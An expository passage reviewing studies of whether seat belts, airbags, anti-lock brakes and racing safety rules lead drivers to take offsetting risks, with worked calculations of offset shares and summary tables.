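Leon Robertson argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) that Peltzman had grouped together deaths with different causes. Motorcycling was growing fast in these years, so counting motorcyclists among the people outside cars could make their deaths look like the result of bolder driving by people with seat belts. Robertson separated cars from motorcycles and removed variables that he thought were distorting the results. He then found that the standards had reduced car occupants'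 deaths and had not affected pedestrians' deaths, so he saw no evidence of riskier driving. But he still used national totals, and his result depended on his choice of variables, as Peltzman's had.

Robertson's *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) used much better data than he had four years earlier, covering 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He compared deaths per 100 million miles for regulated and unregulated vehicles, allowing for their type and age. Old and new cars on the road in the same year share the same highways, fuel prices and hospitals, so this comparison depends much less on the national trend. He estimated that 37,000 more people would have died in those four years without the federal standards. Regulated vehicles also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists,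 which is the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

About 188,000 people died on American roads in those four years, so Robertson's estimate implies a cut of 16 per cent. That is close to the 16.7 per cent Peltzman took from the engineering studies, which would put the offset share near 0. However, many more cars met the standards by the late 1970s than when Peltzman wrote, so the engineering effect was probably larger and the comparison could have missed some offsetting behaviour. Every car built before the standards was also old by then, which made it difficult to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of age and of the kind of people who drive old cars.

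Economists published three replies in 1984 and 1985. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, returned to yearly national figures and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, re-examined the belief, by then held by many researchers, that the standards had failed to save lives because safer cars led to more dangerous driving. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data and found strong signs that the standards had reduced deaths and little or no evidence of offsetting behaviour.

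In *Buckle Up or Slow Down?* (1993), Robert Chirinko and Edward Harper again found enough offsetting behaviour to weaken the effect of safety rules.

In a 1994 study in the American Economic Review, Theodore Keeler used data from 2,627 counties in 1970 and 1980 to get around the shortage of yearly observations. He measured regulation with an index of how dangerous the cars in each state were expected to be, based on their age. A car from before 1966 scored 1 and one from the late 1970s scored 0.6, meaning 40 per cent less expected risk. If the standards worked, counties with lower scores should have had fewer deaths. Keeler found no statistically significant effect in either year and took this as support for offsetting behaviour.

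His estimates are much too imprecise to support that conclusion. He estimated the effect of the index on the logarithm of the death rate at 18.6 in 1970 (standard error 25.9) and 15.0 in 1980 (standard error 22.0). With no offsetting behaviour, a fall in the index from 1 to 0.6 should cut deaths by 40 per cent, an effect of about 1.3. With complete offset, the effect should be 0. The standard errors are more than 15 times the difference between these two values, so the results are compatible with either. The large number of counties helped only a little, because Keeler gave every county in a state the same score. With Alaska and Oklahoma left out, he had about 48 different scores to compare each year.

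Keeler's other tests are more informative. He found strong evidence that comparing counties in a single year would give biased results, because the counties differed in ways his variables did not capture. This is a reason to distrust Peltzman's comparison of states too. Keeler also found that the relationships between deaths and his other variables changed between 1970 and 1980. Peltzman's projection works only if the relationships from before 1966 still held afterwards.

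| Study | Data | Method | Implied offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman, 1975 | National figures by year; states | Projects the earlier death rate past the start of the standards | About 1 |
| Robertson, 1977 | National figures | Separates cars from motorcycles and drops some variables | About 0 |
| Robertson, 1981 | 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes, 1975–78 | Compares regulated and unregulated vehicles per mile | About 0 on Peltzman's benchmark |
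| Crandall and Graham | National figures by year | New estimates of the yearly relationship | Above 0 but well below 1 |
| Garbacz | A richer data set than Peltzman's | Peltzman's basic model | About 0 |
| Keeler | 2,627 counties, 1970 and 1980 | Compares areas with safer and less safe cars | Too imprecise to tell |

A complete offset looks unlikely given Robertson's vehicle data, the table's best evidence on total deaths. Choosing between no offset and a moderate one is harder because Crandall and Graham disagreed with Garbacz about it, although all three thought the standards had saved lives.

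### Peltzman's later view and the critique of crash research

In his interview with Strong, Peltzman called his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in today, he would ask her to redo it. He still thought it had given a provocative answer to a well-posed question. He also complained that people wrongly thought he opposed wearing belts. He said his critics accept that people react to safety rules and disagree only about how much. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson and Garbacz found little or no sign that people reacted to the car standards.

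Peltzman has also put more weight on progress that would have happened without regulation. In *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (2007), he argued that such progress often brings the benefits a rule was meant to achieve, though more slowly. Road deaths seem to fit this. Maheshri and Winston report that the American road death rate fell by an average of 3 per cent a year from 1920 to 2010, a period that began more than 40 years before the federal standards. But a series of separate improvements, some required by law, could produce the same steady decline. The rate has not fallen since 2010.

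NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates lives saved without using the yearly trend. It starts from the people who died in crashes and uses its estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many more would have died without the devices. This assumes that the same crashes would have happened without them. If belts caused extra crashes by making drivers bolder, the calculation would not subtract the deaths in those crashes from the lives saved.

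Vikram Maheshri of the University of Houston and Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution apply this criticism to road safety research in general. A person's risk of dying on the road is the chance of having a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Crash tests and police accident reports provide information only about the chance of dying in a crash. If belts cut that chance by 45 per cent, but people who wear them have 20 per cent more crashes, their total risk falls by only 34 per cent (1 − 0.55 × 1.2). The error can also go the other way, since cautious people are more likely to buckle up and may crash less often.

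Maheshri and Winston prefer to compare death rates across whole states, which include drivers who never crash. This works best when states adopt a rule at different times, as they did with laws requiring seat belt use, because researchers can then compare each state with others that did not yet have the law. Peltzman's study used whole populations but lacked this variation in timing, so his estimate is also weak by this standard.

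Crash tests and police reports mostly suggest that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of state belt laws find cuts of 4 to 9 per cent. Maheshri and Winston, who compare these results, acknowledge that the studies measure different things but attribute the gap to bias in the larger estimates.

Bias on that scale is hard to believe. A belt that cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45 per cent would reduce the total risk by as little as 10 per cent only if wearing it made people crash 64 per cent more often (0.90 ÷ 0.55 = 1.64). A simpler explanation for most of the gap is that a belt law persuades only some people to start wearing one. If a law raises belt use from 30 to 50 per cent and belts work as well as the crash studies suggest, deaths among car occupants should fall by about 10 per cent even if nobody drives differently. The fall in all road deaths would be smaller,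 because belts do not protect pedestrians.

Maheshri and Winston's check against recent history has a similar weakness. Belt use rose from about 70 per cent in 2000 to 92 per cent in 2023, while road deaths fell by about 2 per cent, and they consider that fall much closer to the smaller estimates. But if belts cut a wearer's risk by 45 per cent, this rise in use would be expected to cut deaths among car occupants by 14 per cent, not 45. The 2 per cent is also the fall in total deaths, not deaths per mile, and Americans drove more miles in 2023 than in 2000. Deaths per mile fell much faster than total deaths, by about 30 per cent between 1994 and 2017 according to LibreTexts.

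They are still right on their central point, that researchers who look only at crashes cannot tell whether a device has changed the number of crashes. Maheshri and Winston hope that sensors in cars and along roads will help by recording how people drive on the great majority of trips, which end safely. Researchers could then directly compare how people drive with and without a device, though they would still have to allow for the possibility that cautious people are more likely to choose the safer car.

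## Seat belts, airbags and racing cars

A seat belt is easier to test than most safety devices because the same person can drive with and without it. In 1988 Streff and Geller had volunteers drive a go-kart around an oval track, some with belts and some without, and then had half of them switch. At first the two groups drove at similar speeds, but those who put on a belt after starting without one sped up more than those who had worn it throughout. In the Netherlands, Janssen measured people's driving in a specially equipped car and reported in 1994 that habitual non-wearers showed signs of driving faster once they wore a belt. The volunteers in both experiments knew someone was recording them, and we can't tell from a small rise in speed how many more people will crash.

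In 1982 the geographer John Adams compared road deaths in 18 countries and found that those with seat belt laws had done no better than those without. His comparison covered whole populations, but countries differ in many ways besides their belt laws, and the existence of a law does not show how many people obey it.

### State belt laws

American states allow a better comparison because they passed their belt laws at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) combined the dates of these laws with each state's yearly traffic deaths from 1983 to 1997 and with observers' counts of belt use at road junctions.

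When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes, higher belt use went with fewer deaths in cars. In the raw figures, higher belt use went with more deaths both inside and outside cars. That looks like strong evidence of offsetting behaviour, but it is misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous.

Cohen and Einav then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), and by about 11 points where they could fine only drivers they had stopped for another offence (secondary enforcement). This method fails if states passed the laws because deaths were rising. Cohen and Einav found no sign of this, and argued that the timing of the laws depended mainly on crowded legislative agendas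 and disputes over individual rights.

To test whether belts made people drive more boldly, they looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt does not protect. A 10 per cent rise in belt use, for example from 50 to 55 per cent of drivers, cut deaths in cars by about 1.3 per cent. Deaths outside cars fell by 0.4 per cent, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2.8 per cent to a rise of 2.0 per cent. The change in pedestrian deaths alone was also statistically insignificant, so the growth of motorcycling, which Robertson thought had misled Peltzman, does not explain the result.

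The margin of error leaves room for some offsetting behaviour. If bolder driving really raised deaths outside cars by 2.0 per cent, and people in cars faced the same extra danger, belts would have had to prevent about 3.3 per cent of deaths in cars to produce the net fall of 1.3 per cent. The offset share would then be about 0.6, whereas Cohen and Einav's best estimate is 0 or slightly below.

Seat belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while NHTSA expected 5,536. If NHTSA's figure were the true engineering effect, the offset share would be between 0.46 and 0.73. But Cohen and Einav attributed the gap to how NHTSA measured belt use, which was among drivers in fatal crashes instead of drivers in general.

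A new belt law might also mostly persuade careful people who rarely crash. Their belts would save fewer lives than average even if nobody drove differently. The benefit from each new wearer should then grow as belt use approaches 100 per cent and the most careless drivers start wearing belts. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and did not find it.

One of Cohen and Einav's results does suggest bolder driving. When they related deaths directly to the laws instead of to belt use, primary enforcement was associated with about 8 per cent more deaths outside cars. About 5,000 people a year died outside cars and 35,000 inside them, so if the laws had the same effect nationwide, there would be about 400 more deaths outside cars, roughly a fifth of the 2,100 lives saved inside them. The increase disappeared when they used a different form of the equation, and they suspected an unknown cause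 other than belts.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019, when another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Laws with primary enforcement cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9 per cent, and the main comparisons again showed no effect on people outside cars. The 8 per cent increase was no longer statistically significant with the longer data. However, when they gave more weight to states with more people, most versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after a state tightened its law. A small amount of offsetting behaviour therefore remains possible, but far too little to cancel the benefit of belts.

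### Who buys the safer car?

Airbags are harder to study because, before they became compulsory, drivers chose whether to buy a car with one. Suppose cautious drivers have 4 crashes in every 100 years of driving and reckless drivers have 8. If 70 per cent of airbag buyers are cautious, compared with 40 per cent of other drivers, the buyers average 5.2 crashes and the others 6.4, even if airbags have no effect on how anyone drives. If airbags then make every buyer crash 15 per cent more often, the buyers average 6.0 crashes and still look safer than the others.

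This selection problem can also create a false impression of offsetting behaviour. If reckless people are more likely to choose cars with airbags, those cars will crash more often even if no one drives differently because of the airbags. A simple comparison of cars can produce either error.

Peterson, Hoffer and Millner reported in 1995 that insurance claims for injuries rose for car models after they gained airbags. Harless and Hoffer later questioned whether rental cars in the data had produced that result. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering described this dispute in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) and tried to solve the selection problem by following individual drivers.

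They surveyed licensed drivers in Washington State and matched the answers to the state's accident records for 1992 to 1996. Their sample had 1,307 drivers, about half of whom had been in an accident, and they weighted the results to match the mix of accidents in the state. Over the five years, 271 drivers switched to a vehicle with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. The share of the drivers' vehicles with airbags rose from 12 to 32 per cent, and the share with anti-lock brakes rose from 23 to 42 per cent.

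The model has linked equations for whether a driver has an airbag, whether they have anti-lock brakes, and whether they have a collision or an accident with an evident injury. An unmeasured trait such as caution can affect both what people buy and how often they crash, so Winston and colleagues estimated the equations together to allow for such links. They also needed factors that would make a driver more likely to buy a device without affecting the risk of a crash, so they used insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned another vehicle with the same device.

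The discounts are a reasonable choice, but previous ownership is doubtful. Someone who bought an airbag in an earlier car out of caution is probably still cautious. If so, the model does not fully separate the effect of the airbag from the effect of the buyer's caution.

Married people were more likely to have either device, and people with some college education were more likely to have airbags. Winston and colleagues found no evidence that young men or drivers with traffic violations were especially keen on the devices, and concluded that they had attracted safety-conscious drivers. Because neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, the researchers inferred that drivers had used the extra protection to make faster trips.

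That inference goes well beyond the evidence. Winston and colleagues had no data on speed, following distance or attention, so they estimated only the net effect of each device and attributed the missing benefit to bolder driving. Also, only 16 of the 646 accidents in the original sample involved an evident injury or worse.

The results are very imprecise because there were so few injuries. Airbags appeared to cut the chance of such an injury by about 20 per cent, with a standard error of 25 points, so the 95 per cent range runs from a cut of 69 per cent to a rise of 29 per cent. Winston and colleagues give two figures for the engineering effect. In the main text, NHTSA predicts a 20 per cent cut in injuries, which would make the offset share 0. In a footnote, the predicted cut is as much as 40 per cent, which would make the share 0.5. With the lower figure, the data are compatible with any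 share from about −2.5 to 2.5. In the footnote they concede that they cannot reject partial or complete offset, but they cannot reject zero offset either.

Collisions provide a better test because there were many more of them. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so if they make people drive more boldly, drivers who have them should have more collisions. After adjustment for who bought airbags, those drivers had fewer, although this difference could also be due to chance. The study therefore gives no direct support to the idea that airbags make people drive more boldly.

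Police reports contain more detail about what drivers were doing. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (Traynor, 1993) used individual accident reports and found signs that both aggressive and inattentive driving increase as conditions become safer. Like other studies based only on crashes, it cannot show how common either kind of driving was overall. *The Effects of Varying Safety Conditions on the External Costs of Driving* (Traynor, 1994) found that safer conditions reduced drivers' own accident costs by more than the costs to other people. That could happen without bolder driving, since many devices protect only the people in the car.

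### The same driver in a different car

Comparing a driver's record before and after a change of car removes the effect of any trait that stays the same, such as a cautious temperament. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, did this with about 2.4 million observations from Taiwanese insurance records for 2011 and 2012. They identified people who changed cars between the two years and checked whether the new car had better, worse or similar airbags and brakes. This comparison can still mislead, because people often change cars when their lives change. New parents, for example, may buy a larger car with more airbags and also start driving more carefully.

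Sheehan-Connor (2014), in *Do Behavioral Responses Offset Improved Vehicle Safety?*, described a test in which the driver keeps the same car. American insurers publish crash-test ratings that sometimes apply to similar models from earlier years, so an owner may learn after buying a car that it is safer than he thought. If accidents in that model then become more common, the reason cannot be that the rating attracted worse drivers when the car was new. But many owners may never see the rating, so finding no change would prove little.

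Hoy and colleagues also distinguish devices that soften a crash from devices that help prevent one. In their model, airbags always make a driver less careful, because a crash would do the driver less harm. Better brakes could make a driver more or less careful. They may let an inattentive driver stop in time, which makes care less valuable, or help an alert driver avoid dangers that would be unavoidable with worse brakes, which makes care more valuable. This partly conflicts with Elvik's expectation that people would react more to devices that prevent accidents. But the airbag result follows from the model's assumptions, and a driver who rarely thinks about crashing may not react at all.

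### More crashes and fewer injuries in racing

Motor racing avoids much of the selection problem because NASCAR, which runs the main American stock car races, decides what safety equipment the cars must have. A cautious driver cannot simply choose more protection than his rivals. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) quotes the economist Russell Sobel as saying that he could also study the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather.

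Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong support for offsetting behaviour. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that they used race and accident data from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10 per cent improvement in safety led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving. Total injuries still fell, according to a passage by Sobel and Nesbit quoted in the economics blog post *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010).

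If a 10 per cent improvement means 10 per cent fewer injuries per accident, and accidents rise by 2 per cent in line with reckless driving, injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their old level. The fall is 8.2 per cent instead of 10, so the offset share is 0.18. Accidents would have to rise by more than 11 per cent before injuries increased.

A racing driver has a reason to respond this way. Suppose overtaking in a narrow gap is worth $10,000 to him and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a crash. A crash would cost him $100,000 in lost winnings, and he would pay another $200,000 to avoid the injury it might cause. The expected cost of overtaking is 5 per cent of $300,000, or $15,000, so he stays behind. If new equipment reduces the $200,000 for injury to $50,000, the expected cost falls to $7,500, and he tries to pass. More drivers will then crash, but each crash will do less harm to the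 driver. The lost winnings still discourage drivers from taking every chance.

Sobel and Nesbit also examined five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that they had more accidents as cars became safer. This makes it less likely that newcomers with a different driving style caused the increase. But the five were also getting older, and stock car racing changed in many ways over two decades, so safer cars may not explain the whole increase.

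Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single rule. According to the blog post *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), their data cover the introduction of the HANS device, a restraint that stops a driver's head from whipping forward in a crash and fracturing the base of the skull. Pope and Tollison found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, who do not wear the device. Peltzman had expected this shift in risk on public roads, but Cohen and Einav did not find it there.

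The device's effect is hard to isolate. NASCAR made it compulsory in 2001, and tracks began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002, according to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*. Drivers may have responded to both changes. They may also have driven unusually carefully for a while after the champion Dale Earnhardt died at Daytona in February 2001, and then relaxed. No driver died in NASCAR's top three series between then and late 2015, when Building Speed published its article, so if drivers did become more reckless, it did not cancel the protection against death.

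The highest estimate comes from Formula One. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, found that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which implies an offset share of about 1. Drivers reacted more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them.

The Open University puts deaths among the world's best racing drivers at about three a year around 1969, when the drivers' association boycotted the Belgian Grand Prix because the track had too few crash barriers. At that rate, about 33 would die in 11 seasons, and chance could move the total up or down by five or six, enough to hide a moderate safety benefit. Cars were also getting faster, partly because Formula One doubled its maximum engine size in 1966. If Potter's estimates did not fully allow for this,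 some of the apparent offset came from better engines rather than from drivers taking more risks.

### Why commuters are different

Racing rewards small gains in speed much more than ordinary driving does. Frick and Humphreys (2011), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, describe racing as a tournament in which large payoffs depend on finishing order. A driver who goes slightly faster may win, so a rival who wants to keep up has to take more risks too. A commuter who drives 3 per cent faster on a 30-minute journey saves less than a minute, and usually loses some of that at red lights.

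Race organisers may also gain from bolder driving. Sobel and Nesbit suggested that some fans enjoy crashes as long as nobody gets hurt, so safer cars could make the sport more popular. On public roads, however, governments try to prevent crashes, and police can stop people who speed.

Sobel has argued that ordinary drivers would keep their distance if metal daggers stuck out of their steering wheels. They probably would, because a dagger is impossible to ignore. But a belt or an airbag barely changes how a car feels, and most people seldom think about the crash in which they would need it.

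Racing may not give an upper limit for everyone else, because racing drivers already take so many risks that they may have little room to add more, while ordinary drivers have plenty. The table gives the offset shares that these studies imply.

| Study | Implied offset share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Einav, belts | About 0, possibly up to 0.6 | Deaths outside cars are too few for a precise estimate |
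| Winston and colleagues, airbags | 0 or 0.5, depending on the engineering figure | Only 16 accidents with an evident injury |
| Sobel and Nesbit, NASCAR | About 0.2 | Assumes that accidents rise in line with reckless driving |
| Potter, Formula One | About 1 | Few casualties, and cars were getting faster |

The airbag study hardly narrows the range. The other three suggest that offset shares are low when people gain little from extra speed and rarely notice the device, and can be high when small gains are valuable and death is a constant concern. But reward alone cannot explain the pattern, since NASCAR and Formula One drivers both raced for prizes, yet the two estimates are far apart.

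The size of the original danger may explain some of the difference. In the 1990s, about 1.75 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, according to Winston and colleagues. If each driver covers 12,000 miles a year, that is roughly one death a year for every 5,000 drivers, including passengers and pedestrians. Formula One drivers in the 1960s regularly saw their rivals die, so they had much more reason to notice when crashes became easier to survive.

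## Anti-lock brakes: test tracks, taxis and crash records

A driver who stamps on the brake pedal in an emergency can easily lock the wheels. Locked front wheels make the car slide straight ahead whichever way the driver steers, and locked rear wheels can make it spin. Anti-lock brakes detect that a wheel is about to lock, release its brake until it rolls again, and then reapply it. They repeat this many times a second for as long as the driver keeps pressing firmly. The driver can therefore steer around an obstacle while braking, and on many surfaces the car also stops in a shorter distance.

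Elvik expected drivers to react more to devices that can prevent a crash, such as anti-lock brakes, than to those that protect people in one, such as belts and airbags. BMW, Lincoln and Mercedes made anti-lock brakes standard on some models in 1985. From 1994, at least 55 per cent of new American cars had them.

### What the test tracks promised

Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles equipped with anti-lock brakes, switching the system off for some stops. Kahane and Dang (2009) report in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* that no vehicle turned out of line in 494 emergency stops on a straight course with the system on, compared with about half the stops with it off. With the system on, the vehicles could also follow a curve or change lanes on a wet surface while braking as hard as possible.

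The effect on stopping distance varied much more with the surface.

| Surface | Typical stopping distance with anti-lock brakes |
|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 5% shorter |
| Wet asphalt or concrete | 14% shorter |
| Wet epoxy, about as slippery as ice | 10% shorter |
| Wet road sealant | 43% shorter |
| Gravel | 28% longer |

On gravel or loose snow, locked wheels push up a heap of material in front of them, which helps slow the car. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels rolling, which prevents the heap from forming, so the car takes longer to stop.

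Drivers could cancel these gains by going slightly faster. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so driving 8 per cent faster on a wet road cancels a 14 per cent shorter stop (1 ÷ √0.86 = 1.08). On dry concrete, an increase of less than 3 per cent is enough. From 60 mph, that means speeding up to about 65 mph in the wet or 61.5 mph in the dry. A faster car also travels further before the driver reacts, so the true figures are lower still. A researcher looking for offsetting behaviour on dry roads may therefore have to detect a difference of about 1 mph.

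*A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) reports that a German study in 1986 predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of crashes involving injury or heavy damage. In 1991 the US Congress told NHTSA to consider new braking standards, including anti-lock brakes.

However, the test drivers were experts who knew that they had to press hard. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment with ordinary drivers, who thought that researchers were studying their normal driving. After 15 minutes, a polystyrene car suddenly moved into their path. On dry pavement, 69 per cent did not brake hard enough to lock the wheels of a car without anti-lock brakes or to activate the system in a car that had them. Even if nobody drove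 more boldly, anti-lock brakes therefore probably helped less in everyday traffic than the track results suggested.

### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

The theory of risk homeostasis implied that anti-lock brakes would not reduce crashes in the long run. The German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl were able to test this in the early 1980s because few cars had the brakes. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without them, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer car. They collected crash records from 1981 to 1983 and data on how the drivers drove in 1985 and 1986.

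Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), reports that the two groups had similar crash rates but different kinds of crashes. Wilde, who features the study prominently in his book *Target Risk*, puts the total at 747 crashes. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher crash rate, though chance could explain the difference. They had fewer crashes that were the taxi driver's fault and more that were not. Evans says the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented, so the brakes still reduced harm, but Wilde says severity was the same in both groups.

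Wilde also reports that hidden instruments in ten cabs of each kind recorded more very hard braking in those with anti-lock brakes. Observers posing as passengers made 113 trips and found that drivers with the brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more conflicts with other traffic. The sharper bends are better evidence of bolder driving than the hard braking, because a car with anti-lock brakes can slow down more sharply without skidding. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers used up the safety gain, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes worked in certain conditions.

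Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of offsetting behaviour than any comparison of people who chose their own cars, but the crash count is not conclusive. If the 747 crashes divided about evenly between the two groups, chance alone could have changed the comparison by about 15 per cent in either direction, so the study could have missed part of the benefit that engineers had predicted. Bolder driving may also not explain all the additional crashes, because a taxi that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react.

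For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed traffic on the way to Oslo airport and matched 213 taxis to questionnaires that their drivers filled in on arrival. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely than those without. They did not travel faster, but the traffic was dense, so drivers may have had no chance to speed up. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also wore seat belts less often, though differences between the drivers or their cars might explain this.

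Sagberg and colleagues, like Elvik, had expected drivers to react more to anti-lock brakes than to airbags. The results for following distance supported this view over the model by Hoy et al., in which airbags always make drivers less careful. But nobody had assigned the Oslo taxis to drivers at random, so drivers who already followed closely may have been more likely to have cars with anti-lock brakes.

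Taxi drivers are also unusually likely to react. They spend all day in the car, so they have time to learn what its brakes can do, and they can earn more by finishing a trip sooner.

### How ordinary drivers reacted

Mazzae and colleagues describe a closed-course experiment by Smiley and Rochford, in which 40 people drove with anti-lock brakes and 40 with standard ones. Everyone in the anti-lock group heard an explanation of the brakes' benefits, and half also practised emergency stops. The drivers who had practised drove faster than those with standard brakes, on both wet and dry surfaces, but the drivers who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster. A driver who has felt the car stop straight on a wet road has much better reason to trust the brakes than one who has only heard about them.

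Few drivers get that practice. In an American telephone survey, 18 per cent of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes, and 65 per cent of those who had them had received no instruction. Some owners believed the brakes let them follow other cars more closely. A few drivers said they would drive differently if they had anti-lock brakes.

Mazzae and colleagues looked for the same effect on public roads. They pointed a laser speed gun and a video camera from bridges over four Ohio highways with 65 mph speed limits, and measured cars as they drove away so that drivers would not notice in time to slow down. They recorded nearly 10,000 licence plates and used registration records to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Average speeds did not differ significantly between cars with and without them on wet or dry pavement, and the researchers concluded that drivers were not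 adapting to the brakes in real traffic.

That conclusion is too strong. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at all four sites, which would happen by chance only about one time in 16 if the brakes had no effect. Newer cars were also faster and more likely to have anti-lock brakes, so the cars' age may explain the small difference. More importantly, the study measured only speed, on main highways in daylight and usually without rain. It could not detect drivers following more closely, as they did in Oslo, or taking bends more sharply, as they did in Munich.

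### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Evans worked for General Motors, which made anti-lock brakes standard on seven models in 1992. The brakes had not been available on any of the seven the year before, so he could compare nearly identical cars with and without them. Because he did not know how far the cars had travelled, he compared crashes on wet roads with crashes on dry ones.

In Texas, the cars with the brakes had 579 wet-road and 3,118 dry-road crashes, and those without had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was 26 per cent lower with the brakes (579/3,118 ÷ 1,219/4,865 = 0.74). But the ratio was also 10 per cent lower for other 1992 cars than for 1991 cars, for reasons unrelated to the brakes. After Evans allowed for this, the reduction was 18 per cent (0.74 ÷ 0.90 = 0.82). For five states together, the reduction was 10 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points.

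Such a ratio can fall either because the brakes prevented crashes on wet roads or because drivers with the brakes had more crashes on dry ones. Offsetting behaviour on dry roads would therefore look like a benefit on wet roads.

Evans and Gerrish also studied rear-end crashes. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely to hit the car ahead but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from about 3 to 57 per cent. Both figures rest on the assumption that the brakes do not affect side impacts, which Evans and Gerrish used as a measure of exposure. If the brakes reduced side impacts by 10 per cent, cars with them would be 39 per cent less likely to hit the car ahead and 17 per cent more likely to be hit from behind.

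This pattern resembles the one in Munich, where cabs with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes that were their drivers' fault and more that were not. It also makes it unlikely that drivers cancelled the benefit of the brakes by following more closely, at least on wet roads, because they would then have hit the car ahead more often. Some of the danger had moved to the car behind, which might still have ordinary brakes.

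Anti-lock brakes may also reduce the harm in crashes that other people cause. Berlemann and Matthes (2010) studied German crash records in *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* and found less damage when the car that didn't cause the crash had anti-lock brakes or stability control. Their data included only crashes in which someone was injured, so they could not show whether cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more or less often.

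The most worrying results concerned cars that left the road. Evans found that, relative to other crashes, rollovers were 39 per cent more common in cars with anti-lock brakes, with a standard error of 16 points, while crashes with pedestrians were 22 per cent less common. NHTSA's first study of fatal crashes, covering 1989 to 1993, compared the last two model years without the brakes to the first two with them. For every 100 fatal collisions between vehicles on dry roads, there were 42 fatal rollovers or crashes into fixed objects without the brakes and 54 with them, an increase of 28 per cent. Farmer and colleagues, at the American insurers' road safety institute, found the same increase. In their study, cars with anti-lock brakes were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants and less likely to be in crashes that killed other people. The overall effect on fatal crashes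 was close to zero.

In 1996, NHTSA indefinitely postponed requiring anti-lock brakes because the crash records showed no clear net benefit. Evans cites a Canadian study in which insurance claims were 9 per cent less frequent but cost 10 per cent more each, so the total cost was almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.00).

Broughton and Baughan sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners in 1999 and received about 21,000 usable replies, which described 1,684 accidents. Drivers with anti-lock brakes reported about 10 per cent fewer accidents, but they were more likely to be middle-aged men. Adjusting for age, sex, experience and mileage reduced the difference to 3 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 12 per cent fewer accidents to 7 per cent more. Men up to 55 had 16 per cent fewer accidents with the brakes, older men had 10 per cent more and women had 18 per cent more, though both increases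 could be due to chance. The survey left out anyone who died in a crash, so it is weak evidence about the deaths that worried American researchers.

By 2009 Kahane and Dang had much more data. They used crashes from 1995 to 2007 to compare cars of the same models with and without anti-lock brakes, and allowed for the airbags that many models had gained at about the same time.

| Cars with anti-lock brakes, 1995–2007 | Fatal crashes | All crashes |
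|---|---|---|
| All types | Down 1% | Down 6% |
| Running off the road | Up 9% | Up 1% |
| Running off wet, snowy or icy roads | Up 34% | Up 13% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | Down 13% | Up 8% |
| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | Down 4% | Down 17% |
| The same, on wet, snowy or icy roads | Down 12% | Down 37% |

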